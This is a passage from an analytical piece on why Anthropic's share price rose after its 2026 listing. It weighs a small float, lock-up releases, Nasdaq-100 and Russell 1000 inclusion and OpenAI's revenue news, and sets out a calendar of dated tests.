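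Company news fits the timing better. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on theoretical attacks against two widely used encryption methods, and its shares rose 15.9%. Three days later, they rose another 8.3% on the day it joined seven other technology companies in backing US government advice to adopt new encryption standards. The security companies Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike were each up about 13% at one point, while chipmakers fell, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Stock Surges Nearly 9%, Reaches New All-Time High*. Investors seem to have expected more demand for security products, which is much narrower than an expectation of faster AI growth in general.

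finanzen.at's *Anthropic-Aktie im Höhenflug* (2026) reports that news also emerged on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. A delay would normally lower expected revenue, at least temporarily, so either investors thought the encryption research mattered more, or something else was pushing up the price. finanzen.at's *Anthropic Just Got More Good News. Is the AI Stock a Buy?* (2026) mentions analysts' buy recommendations and Anthropic's entry into a widely followed MSCI index.

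The small float probably made these moves larger. At most 1.44 billion shares could trade in late November: 1.127 billion from the offering and up to 315 million that employees and other insiders could sell from the first day. At $126 each, they were worth about $182 billion. Yet the value of Anthropic's outstanding shares rose by over $570 billion between 25 November and 4 December, because that value is calculated by applying the latest trading price to every share, including those still locked up.

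But a small float alone can't explain why the price turned upwards, since the float did not shrink. Some investors must have become keener to buy, or less keen to sell.

Index funds were one likely source of demand, because they have to buy a company's shares when it joins their index, regardless of price. On 1 December, J.P. Morgan predicted that Anthropic would soon join the Nasdaq-100 and that funds would need $12.7 billion of its shares (CNA, *Anthropic seen joining Nasdaq 100 in annual reshuffle, J.P. Morgan says*). Other estimates are around $6 billion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected*, 2026).

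Nasdaq confirmed the entry after the market closed on 3 December, and the shares rose from $121.04 to $125.25 in evening trading, according to *Anthropic Aktie*. This added about $56 billion to the value of the outstanding shares, more than four times the larger estimate of what the funds would buy. Index entry doesn't change Anthropic's products or customers, so this is the clearest sign in the record that demand for the shares can move the price by itself. But it is a single reaction in thin trading, and a report about OpenAI's revenue soon sent the price down to $115.11, so we can't tell whether the gain would have lasted.

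### Dated tests

The next few months should provide better evidence. The calendar below combines the index dates with the lock-up schedule in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) and *Anthropic Aktie*. The last column assumes that holders may sell as many shares as the schedule allows.

| Date | Event | Anthropic shares free to trade |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2026 | SpaceX's lock-up ends for up to 798 million shares | 1.44 billion |
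| After the close on 11 December | Anthropic joins the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies | 1.44 billion |
| 15 December | Release of up to 303 million Anthropic shares | 1.75 billion |
| 21 December | Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 | 1.75 billion |
| 5 January 2027 | Release of up to 303 million | 2.05 billion |
| 19 January | Release of up to 353 million | 2.40 billion |
| 2 February | Release of up to 353 million | 2.75 billion |
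| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | Release of about 1.7 billion | 4.5 billion |
| After first-quarter results, or by 17 May | Release of about 3.0 billion | 7.5 billion |

Founders and holders of more than 0.5% of the company may have to wait up to 365 days.

If a scarcity of shares is keeping the price high, Anthropic's shares should do worse than other AI shares as the releases approach, even without bad news about the business. The gap should be widest around the large releases in 2027. Gains made before the shares join the indexes should fade once the funds have bought, and daily price swings should shrink as the float grows. In the model by Hong and colleagues, doubling the float lowers the price by 7% to 23% if speculation accounts for 80% of the price. Anthropic's float could nearly double by February.

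If investors have instead raised their expectations, the price should hold up as the float grows fivefold by May. It should move mainly in response to news about revenue, costs and new models, and analysts' revenue forecasts should rise with it. If the higher expectations apply to AI in general, other developers' valuations should rise too.

The December dates are poor tests of whether scarcity affected the share price. The research firm Intropic estimates that index funds will buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year, according to the Korea Times. That is up to 294 million of the original 980 million shares, almost the same number that holders may sell from 15 December. If the price stays steady that week, scarcity may not have mattered, or the funds may have bought what the holders sold.

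A stock can fall when it joins an index. Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* reports that SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq-100 in July. Traders who know the date can buy beforehand and sell to the index funds, in which case much of the effect on the price comes before the stock joins.

Anthropic's normal price swings are a bigger obstacle. On the seven trading days in the record with a known daily change, the shares typically moved about 9%. If that continued, the usual variation over ten days would be about 28%. Ofek and Richardson found an average fall of 5.3% in the ten days up to the end of a lock-up, and a fall that small would be impossible to detect in a single stock that moves so much. Observers would have to combine several releases or wait for the larger ones. But the release of 1.7 billion shares comes just after Anthropic's annual results, so the new supply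 and news about the business will reach the market in the same week.

Sales by insiders will also be hard to interpret. Existing shareholders paid an average of $11.49 a share, so they might sell at $126 to buy a house or diversify, even if they think the company is worth more.

Lending fees and short selling may be more informative than the price. If the shares become cheaper to borrow, short selling increases and the price falls, then the difficulty of shorting was probably keeping the price up. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, also points to a coming launch of futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date. Pessimists can use futures to bet on a fall without borrowing shares. If the price holds once futures are available, scarcity of shares becomes a less convincing explanation for it.

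### What one listed developer can show

Reuters describes Anthropic as the first publicly traded company focused entirely on AI, although Zhipu AI and MiniMax, which are much smaller, listed earlier. No other listed company is similar enough to Anthropic for a comparison to separate expectations about AI from expectations about Anthropic itself.

OpenAI's revenue was reportedly running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, almost unchanged since September and nearly 20% below its target. On 4 December, the Nasdaq fell 2.4% and Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom each lost about 8% (The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble*), but Anthropic rose 4.1%.

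Anthropic's shares rose that day while chipmakers' shares fell, so an analyst watching only one of the two could have concluded either that investors had become more optimistic about AI or that they had become less so. Nvidia's shareholders alone lost well over $250 billion, while Anthropic's gained roughly $65 billion. But Nvidia had problems of its own, including its chief executive's testimony to the Senate and a report that it would file its quarterly accounts late.

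Investors may have thought that Anthropic was winning customers from OpenAI. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned about $17 billion and OpenAI about $10 billion, according to AktienCheck's *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026). A customer who switches adds to Anthropic's revenue but not to the sector's. Similarly, NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* notes that slower growth at OpenAI does not establish that demand for AI has collapsed.

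Anthropic could also benefit if OpenAI bought fewer chips. Anthropic took a $5 billion charge in the third quarter because strong demand had forced it to pay extra for computing hardware. Weaker demand across the sector could reduce that cost, so Anthropic's profits can move in the opposite direction from AI spending as a whole.

Anthropic's shares rose 52% between the closes of 25 November and 4 December, while the combined value of Anthropic and OpenAI rose about 22%, from about $2.9 trillion to $3.5 trillion. This suggests that Anthropic's price exaggerated any improvement in the outlook for AI developers. The combined values add Anthropic's fully diluted value at each close to the valuation OpenAI was seeking, which Mint's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Intel shares tumble up to 14%* reports was cut from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. The 22% is only approximate because OpenAI's figures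 are asking prices and the earlier one dates from September.

Anthropic's policies are another reason its share price is an imperfect measure of expected AI progress. Amodei said on the day of the listing that the company would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would not bend to business pressure. Buyers of its public shares don't have enough votes to overrule him. Investors could become more confident that powerful AI is close and still pay less for Anthropic's shares if they expected it to hold back its models while competitors released theirs.

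OpenAI may list in 2027. Analysts could then measure how closely its shares and Anthropic's move together after news about AI. Investors are more likely to have changed their view of the sector if both rise, and their view of which company will win customers if one rises while the other falls.
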